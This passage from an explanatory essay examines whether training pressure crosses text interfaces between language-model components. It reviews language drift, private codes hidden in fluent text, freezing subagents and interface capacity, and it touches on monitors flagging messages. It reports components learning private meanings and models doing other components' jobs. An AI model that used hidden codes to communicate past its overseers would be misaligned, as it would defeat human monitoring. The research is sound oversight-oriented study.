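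A component's access to information affects whether it takes over another component's job. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a manager model that was supposed to delegate programming work. When it had access to the code repository, it read the files and investigated the problem itself instead of assigning that to a worker, and the system did worse. Restricting it to text made it delegate more. The decomposer that wrote "Pecos County" could also do another component's work, because its designers had given it the passages that contained the name.

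## Does the text between components keep its ordinary meaning?

The decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained leaked answers in ordinary English, so "Pecos County" still meant Pecos County. But a final reward doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meaning. If a query writer and a reader learn together, and the reader learns to treat "punk" as "child", a query with the wrong word earns as much reward as one with the right word. This is language drift, in which training moves generated text away from ordinary human usage or meaning. Researchers have observed it since 2017, mostly in small networks.

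### Codes invented from scratch

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) placed simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a particular landmark. It could tell the others its goal only by sending symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which had no meaning at the start. The agents shared one reward, and Gumbel-softmax let gradients pass through the symbols.

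The agents settled on separate symbols for actions, landmarks and, in larger groups, one another. They typically sent the symbol for "go to" before the one for the destination, because the listener could start moving toward the middle of the landmarks while it waited. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. The code was regular enough for Mordatch and Abbeel to label the symbols by hand, but they had encouraged this regularity by penalizing large vocabularies.

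Other agents learned codes that worked but had no such structure. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents, each with 64 symbols, solved every training case but got only 25.6% of new cases fully right. They developed a code built from reusable parts only in a more restricted setup, where they got 74.4% of new cases fully right.

These agents, like those in the early comparisons of gradient estimators, started with no language. A pipeline of language models starts with English, so the more relevant question is whether the models keep using it.

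### Agents that start with English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) jointly trained two components that could already translate, one from French into English and the other from that English into German. The first learned by REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The second learned to predict that sentence from the first component's English output.

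Training did not take the quality of the English into account, but human translations were available to measure it afterwards. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

| Joint training | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second component only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both components | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
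| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching a picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

When both components trained freely, one English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". In one run, the first component wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child". In the published examples, the second component correctly translated "punk" as the German word for child. No training example had linked the two words, so the components must have learned this meaning together.

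*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) correctly cites this experiment as evidence that readable communication is not automatically stable when agents are optimized to work together. But the drift wasn't necessary for good German. Most of the improvement came from training the second component, and letting the English change added only about two points. The pipelines with constraints did better in both languages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of messages that training had to search.

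A message's meaning can also drift while its text still looks normal. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to identify which one. A speaker and listener that learned a code from scratch succeeded 98% of the time on the harder pairs. People given the same messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

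In a stricter test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training left the image-processing networks unchanged, human listeners did slightly better than the trained listener, with 92% accuracy against 88%. When training could change those networks in both agents, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and that of human listeners fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Training had evidently given the caption some further meaning for the two agents, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

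Earlier in the same study, a speaker used "tree" for "ground", which anyone looking at the picture would notice. Someone comparing the hat caption with its picture would find no such mismatch.

### Three theorems about outcome rewards

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies this question mathematically for a single model that writes out its reasoning and then an answer. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

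They define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. For one prompt this is

Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / π(t) )

where t is a complete text (reasoning plus answer), P(t) is the probability that a person would write it and π(t) is the probability that the model would. Drift is zero if the two always match. It becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people do write.

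Suppose there are only two possible reasoning texts, a clear one that people write 99% of the time and a garbled one that they write 1% of the time. Let q be the model's probability of writing the clear one, and ignore the answers for now. The drift rises from 0 at q = 0.99 to 0.64 at q = 0.5, 4.5 at q = 0.01 and 9.1 at q = 0.0001.

**An outcome reward allows unlimited drift (Theorem 1).** Suppose the model gives the right answer after either text. Its reward is then 1 whatever q is, so q can fall toward zero and the drift can grow without limit while the reward stays the same. The general proof works the same way, by gradually mixing the starting model with one that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer.

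By Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example texts, limits drift. Suppose 90% of the examples are clear and 10% garbled, and q starts at 0.5. The training loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which starts at 0.69. Any q below 0.5 would raise it, so if training never raises the loss, the drift can't exceed its starting value of 0.64. In general, a model that almost never produces texts found in the examples has a very high loss, which rules out unlimited drift.

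The limit may be too high to be useful, though, because its formula multiplies by the largest ratio of how often people write a given text to how often the examples contain it. For example, a model trained to imitate gibberish will write gibberish, even though its drift is finite.

**Any cap on drift lowers the highest possible reward (Theorem 3).** People sometimes give wrong answers, but a model with the maximum reward never does. It therefore gives zero probability to something people write, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model under a cap would raise that model's reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because otherwise the original model would not have been the best under it.

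### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 shows that drift can happen, but Sullivan and Koller say an outcome reward does not by itself cause it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The definition also counts changes that don't affect readability. If people use two equally clear sentences half the time each, and a model writes the first 99.99% of the time, the model's drift is 3.9. A model that always wrote the same perfect English sentence would have infinite drift.

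The bigger problem with Theorem 3 is that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, as Sullivan and Koller grant. For example, suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model that reasons exactly as people do but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37. A cap of 0.37 would therefore reduce reward by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even with no change in the reasoning.

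Sullivan and Koller reply that this still counts as language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept the human reasoning but gave the right answer would often write faulty reasoning before a correct answer, so the reasoning could no longer mean what it used to. That is a fair objection to copying human mistakes, but the formula also counts it as drift when a model writes correct reasoning in clear English that few people would have found. The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping text readable must lower the reward, or how much a given cap would lower it. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

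### New tasks and familiar ones

Their experiments test the narrower idea that drift appears when reinforcement learning has to teach a model something new. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others, with five random seeds for each.

To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through. Three other language models then guessed the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last column below is the area between the two legibility curves, and a negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

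| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Before training, the models often answered a problem and then invented new ones, so the last answer, which determined the reward, could belong to a different problem. Qwen could already solve most problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve many more, and only their text became less legible relative to fine-tuning. Comparing runs with similar accuracy gave nearly the same differences.

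When models from the other seeds did the guessing, the reinforcement-trained Llama and Gemma models again did worse than the fine-tuned ones (−0.17 and −0.09). Separate runs had apparently drifted in different directions. The reinforcement-trained Qwen models did better than the fine-tuned ones (+0.56).

These results fit the hypothesis but only weakly test it. Qwen was the only one of the three models for which the task was familiar, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The baseline is fine-tuning rather than the models before training, so some of the gap may come from fine-tuning making the text more predictable. The published examples of drift are mild. In one, the trained Llama model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" when $100 was the price of grooming it. The sentence is false, but a reader could still follow the calculation.

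### From one model's reasoning to messages between components

In these experiments, the same network writes the reasoning and uses it to answer. If it starts using words differently, the weights that interpret the text can change too. A query writer and a reader that train together can adapt to each other in much the same way, and "punk" shows that such a pair can learn a private code.

A frozen reader can't learn new meanings, so if the query writer started writing gibberish, the answers would usually get worse and the reward would fall. The step in the proof of Theorem 1 that substitutes the least human text would therefore fail with a frozen reader. This is an inference from the proof, since Sullivan and Koller tested no pipelines.

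In a partial test, Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. People's success rose for three speakers, from 69% to 75%, 81% to 86% and 86% to 87%, but fell from 71% to 68% for the fourth. With about 400 human judgments per speaker, chance could account for some of these changes. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) also froze one of two negotiating agents, because updating both had "led to divergence from human language".

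However, the text can stop being good English even when the component that reads it is frozen. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, trained a component to rewrite questions for a frozen question-answering system. Before reinforcement learning, it turned a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards, it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?", and 99.8% of its rewritten questions began with "What is name".

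Repeating important words made it easier for the system to match the question to a passage. The component also invented variants such as "densey" for "dense", probably because the system read words letter by letter as well as whole. A frozen reader therefore limits messages to what it already responds to, which includes much that no person would write. Still, the words in these queries mostly kept their usual meanings, and a person could tell what the Gandhi question was about.

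Evidence on language models trained together is limited, and so far it shows less dramatic drift. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew has to identify a hidden killer. Each agent learned to predict the killer from the discussion and was rewarded for messages that moved other crew members toward the right suspect. The agents learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won twice as often as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. Their messages resembled those in human games, but the hat caption shows that ordinary-looking text can still carry a private meaning.

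Models can also develop a code without weight training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the table of treatments. The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had only 150 and could discuss their performance between rounds, agents built on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often developed codes that people could not understand. Average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model of English predicts the messages, was about 1,700, compared with 320 when the agents had neither the tight limit nor the discussions.

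The agents needed the discussions to invent a code. When two components have to discover both halves of a code by chance, as in the earlier calculation for the query writer and the reader, training will rarely find it. Agents that can talk about their messages can agree on one. A newcomer could then learn the code by watching messages and actions, without seeing the discussions. Even weaker models that never invented a code could learn one this way, so a component that uses a private code may still be replaceable.

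### What it costs to keep messages readable

A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. One form subtracts β ln(p/p₀) from the reward, where p is the message's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. If β is 0.05 and training raises the probability of a message containing "punk" from 0.001 to 0.5, the penalty for each use is 0.05 × ln 500 = 0.31, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer. If training raises the probability of "Mike has a hat" from 0.2 to 0.6, the penalty is only 0.05. The penalty therefore discourages strange wording but does little to stop an ordinary sentence from taking on a private meaning.

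In the picture game, a penalty of this kind lowered a speaker's success with its trained listener from 82% to 79% but raised its success with people from 62% to 69%. People still did better, at 78%, with the original captioning model, which had no reward training. Freezing that model and training only a component that chose among 20 of its captions worked better than the penalty, with human success between 78% and 86%.

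As another safeguard, Lewis and colleagues followed every four reinforcement updates with one that trained the negotiator to imitate human dialogue. The negotiator remained understandable, and its average score against the frozen agent rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. However, some of what it learned evidently worked only with its training partner. Against people, it scored 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the version trained only to imitate, because it reached agreement less often.

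The Chinese company DeepSeek used a more specific reward when its reasoning models began mixing languages, rewarding them for writing their reasoning in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

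*Think Natively* (2025) also found that a similar reward reduced a multilingual model's accuracy, but without the reward the model answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite the reward. However, it also found that restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved its performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A restriction on language can therefore help if it steers the model toward a language it knows well.

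None of these rewards measures what the words mean. "Punk" is an English word, so a language-consistency reward would not penalize it. In the translation pipeline, rewarding only likely English made the messages more fluent, but they still lost details and sometimes ended in stray quotation marks. When Lee and colleagues also rewarded messages for matching a picture, they saw no swaps like "punk" for "child".

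*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests meanings directly. Agents apply the same terms to the same events, and a term is certified only if they agree on it closely enough. The agents then reason using only certified terms, and repeat the test later to detect drift. This reduced disagreement by 51% between fine-tuned language models and by 72% to 96% in simulations. Someone inspecting a pipeline could run a similar check by giving its messages to a reader that did not train with the sender. If only the original reader can use a message, as with "Mike has a hat", the message carries information beyond the ordinary meaning of its words.

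## What does stop training pressure at a boundary?

The score-function estimator needs no derivative from downstream, so a text interface alone cannot block training pressure. Any of these conditions can:

- nobody updates the component;
- the score that trains it does not depend on what the other components do;
- its output has no effect on the score.

Even a weak effect on the score creates some training pressure. If message 1 in the two-message example raised B's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points instead of 50, the gradient would fall from 0.125 to 0.006. The trainer would need more than 400 times as many episodes to estimate it with the same relative accuracy, but the average update would still favour message 1.

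Whether an output affects the score can also depend on what developers do between training runs. Suppose a monitoring program flags suspicious messages between components, but its flags never enter the reward. Training then does not directly favour messages that avoid being flagged. But if the developers discard every trained version that gets many flags, the flags become part of the score.

### Frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5

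Moonshot's Agent Swarm, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is the best-documented large system that trains only one side of a text boundary. An orchestrator splits a task into subtasks, creates subagents to work on them in parallel and combines their results. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on saved earlier versions of the model, and training treats their outputs as observations, much as it would treat a web page the orchestrator had opened.

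Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is that credit assignment is ambiguous, since the final answer can be right even when some subagents did poor work, or wrong even when some did well. The other is that training everything together is unstable. The report mentions preserving modularity as a benefit of giving each subagent its own working memory, not as a reason for freezing them.

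The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the whole task. The first, r_parallel, rewards creating subagents. Moonshot added it to counter "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator reverts to doing everything itself. This reward can lead to the opposite fault, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The middle term, r_finish, counters that by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on r_perf.

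Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each episode, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three parallel subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the episode has 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two parallel subtasks of 15 steps reduces the critical steps to 16, while the total work stays at 53 steps. Adding subagents without shortening the longest branch does not reduce the critical steps.

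On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0 on F1 and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 72.7. On BrowseComp, which tests hard web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent scored 60.6%, or 74.9% when it could clear its old context. These results compare a swarm with one agent, so they don't show whether training the subagents too would have been better or worse. Wu and colleagues made that kind of comparison with their harness writer. Joint training beat freezing the writer only after they added several stabilizing measures, which fits Moonshot's second reason.

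Moonshot kept the design for its next model, Kimi K2.6. The help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the subagents to football players who stay frozen while only the coach learns. The evidence that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses the same design is weaker. A newer help page, *Agent Swarm*, names K3 as the current model and repeats the advice to "Freeze the Players". But it also repeats a BrowseComp score of 33.3% for the swarm, less than half of what K2.5 achieved, so evidently much of its text is old. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions an analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once but doesn't describe how K3 learned to direct them.

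There is even less evidence about other large developers. Zhang found that public material from OpenAI and Anthropic describes parallel agents but does not disclose whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train those agents to coordinate.

### What freezing leaves open

Freezing a component stops training pressure only on that component. The trained component still adapts to the frozen one, as Buck and colleagues' question rewriter did. Moonshot's r_finish term directly rewards this adaptation, because the orchestrator gets more reward for subtasks that its particular subagents can finish.

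Freezing the subagents doesn't guarantee the division of labour either. In serial collapse, the orchestrator does all the work itself, even though the subagents' weights never change. Moonshot needed an extra reward to prevent this. Cao and colleagues used a penalty against role drift, called Role Anchor, for a similar purpose.

The frozen component may also change. Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first, to save computing time, and then switched to larger ones. In a caption, *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents used in tests after training as "K2.5-based". If these subagents ran on the final weights, the orchestrator's training had changed them too, since they and the orchestrator were the same model. This is an inference, and Moonshot reports no measurement of it. The effect could be small, because training reinforced only what the model wrote as orchestrator, so any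 change in its behaviour as a subagent would be a side effect.

K3's training could extend this effect. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained nine models separately with reinforcement learning, then trained a final model to match them. If one of the nine learned to direct subagents, and the final model serves as both orchestrator and subagent, then the same weights again contain what it learned as orchestrator and determine what it does as subagent. One could check by running the trained orchestrator with old and new subagents, then running the new subagents under another developer's orchestrator. If the new subagents do better only with their own orchestrator, the two have adapted to each other.

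Developers can also freeze components in turn. If they train the query writer against a frozen reader, then the reader against the new query writer, each stage raises the same final score, so the two are still optimized jointly over time. Wu and colleagues found that this can go badly when the alternating phases are long, but freezing a component today does not guarantee that its next version will be free of this training pressure.

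### Why developers freeze components anyway

Training one component can be much cheaper than training a whole system. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a search component for a frozen generator. The searcher, with 7 billion parameters, writes a query, picks useful documents from the results, and decides whether to search again. Its reward is

accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with the top three documents for the original question

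Jiang and colleagues trained only on questions where the second term was zero, so the reward was 1 whenever the searcher turned a failure into a success.

Training s3 took 20 steps of 120 questions each, or 2,400 examples. The s3 paper compares it with Search-R1, a system by Jin and colleagues that trains one model both to search and to answer. The paper reports that Search-R1 used 170,000 examples and about 2,100 steps, and that training on the same five processors took 114 minutes for s3 and 3,780 minutes for Search-R1.

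They compared search alone by giving the documents each system found to generators that neither system had trained. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of general questions.

| Generator | Plain retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion (used to train s3) | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
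| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

s3 was therefore slightly better with about a seventieth of the examples. The ratio exaggerates the saving, though not by enough to remove it. Jiang and colleagues first ran the 14-billion-parameter generator on the original 169,615 questions and dropped those it could already answer with plain retrieval, which left 70,286. At that rate, finding 2,400 hard questions means checking about 5,800. The 114 minutes is exactly 20 steps of 5.7 minutes each, so it leaves out this filtering. And the 170,000 is the size of the whole Search-R1 run, which may have passed s3's level, or come close to it, much earlier.

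The two systems also learned from different rewards. Search-R1 was rewarded only when its answer exactly matched the correct one. s3 was also rewarded when a longer answer contained the correct one, and Jiang and colleagues compared the systems on this measure. When they trained s3 on exact matches instead, its score with Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9 to 50.5, slightly below plain retrieval. This is probably because a frozen generator keeps answering in full sentences, which rarely match exactly, whatever the searcher finds. Search-R1 could learn to answer briefly. On exact matches, the complete Search-R1 system scored 43.6, and s3 with a frozen generator of the same size scored 17.7.

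The comparison is fair evidence that a useful searcher can be trained with few resources, but it gives weak support to Jiang and colleagues' broader conclusion that training only the searcher is better than end-to-end optimization. Search-R1 uses one model both to search and to answer, and the experiment did not test a version of s3 in which the generator was also trained.

In the table, s3's gain over plain retrieval was 7.0 points with the frozen generator used in training, and 7.6 and 7.8 points with the two not used in training. Its searcher had mostly learned to find documents that any reader could use, whereas Buck and colleagues' rewriter learned wording that suited one peculiar reader. The interface may explain the difference, since s3's searcher can choose among passages that people wrote but cannot reword them.

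### Separate measures of success

A component can keep learning without training pressure from its neighbours if its score doesn't depend on them. DeepRetrieval, another system in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, trains a query writer on recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Recall depends on how the search engine handles queries but not on the reader's mistakes, so the query writer adapts to the search engine but not to the reader. Scoring a component separately blocks pressure only from components that act after the score is measured.

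This isolation seems to have done little harm. With Claude 3 Haiku as the reader, DeepRetrieval raised accuracy from 44.1 for plain retrieval with the same search engine to 52.3, a gain of 8.2 points. s3, which learned from the generator's answers, gained 7.8 points over plain retrieval with a better search engine. The two systems also differ in model size and training data, so this comparison doesn't show which reward is better, but it provides no evidence that a searcher has to learn from the reader to be useful.

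The barrier holds only while the measure used to train a component stays independent of the final result. *Optimas* gives each component a local reward but fits that reward to the final score, so the pressure still gets through. Developers can also let some through when they choose among finished versions. If they train ten query writers on recall and keep the one whose pipeline answers best, the reader has influenced the choice. That choice carries at most 3.3 bits of information (the logarithm of 10 to base 2), whereas 2,400 training episodes with a pass/fail reward can carry up to 2,400 bits. Choosing this way therefore applies much weaker pressure than training on the final reward, although the pressure adds up if developers repeat the choice with every release.

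### Separate owners

When two companies own the two sides of an interface, neither can normally update the other's weights, but each can still train its own component to work with the other's. codepointer reports that Moonshot's training environments for K3 could imitate several agent harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Different groups of tasks used different harnesses. Training with several harnesses should make a model less dependent on any one of them, but the model is still adapting to other companies' components.

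K3 also shows how training can tie a component to its surroundings. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if K3 takes over a session that another model began. Moonshot trained K3 on the assumption that its full reasoning history would always be available. It recommends a harness with verified compatibility, such as its own. The interface is ordinary text, and anyone can connect another harness, but it may work badly.

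The two sides would adapt to a shared score only if their owners had a reason to train on it. A customer might give them a reason by paying them both according to the pipeline's results. Competition could have a weaker effect, because customers tend to keep the models that work well with the rest of their pipelines, and developers notice which models customers keep. There is no good public evidence for either possibility. Zhang notes that K2.6 came with a research preview of coordination between agents from different vendors, which shows interest in such systems but not that anyone has trained one jointly.

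### How much fits through the interface

An interface can also limit how much information one component can pass to another. A 20-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold 20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits, while identifying one of 1,000 possible answers takes about 10. Even if writing normal English left only 3 bits of free choice per token, the message could hold 60 bits. A text interface therefore has ample room for an upstream component to slip the answer into its message, as the decomposer did with "Pecos County".

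A yes/no interface limits what training can achieve, but it does not stop training pressure. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers and the receiver knows only the message. It can make one best guess per message, so with two possible messages it can be right about at most two of the 1,000 answers. Its success rate cannot exceed 0.2%, however long the components train together.

This limit applies to everything the receiver gets in an episode, so ten yes/no messages can together single out one of 1,024 answers. A receiver that has already narrowed the answers to two needs only one such message. Some formats can also carry more information than they seem to. The selector in Chen and colleagues' retrieval pipeline only lists which of ten documents are useful, but there are 1,024 possible selections, enough in principle for a private code with one selection per answer. But training would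 be unlikely to find such a code, partly because the code would often require the selector to forward useless documents.

*SwarmResearch* (2026) includes a much narrower interface between language models. To test whether an orchestrator helps by guiding the search, the researchers let it choose only which existing solution a subagent should try to improve. It could not write instructions for the subagent, so it could not contribute ideas. If each of the 60 iterations added one solution, the last choice would carry about 6 bits. The experiment did not train the models to coordinate, but the same restriction would keep a trained orchestrator from doing the subagents' work. The drawback is that the orchestrator has to choose well. MiniMax-M2.5, the model behind the subagents, struggled as the orchestrator, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

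Narrowing an interface limits what a component can pass on, but it does not stop training pressure. Component A in the two-message example sends only one bit, and the final reward still trains it. The meaning of that bit can also change, as the meaning of the evaluator's verdict did in Zeng and colleagues' mathematics pipeline.
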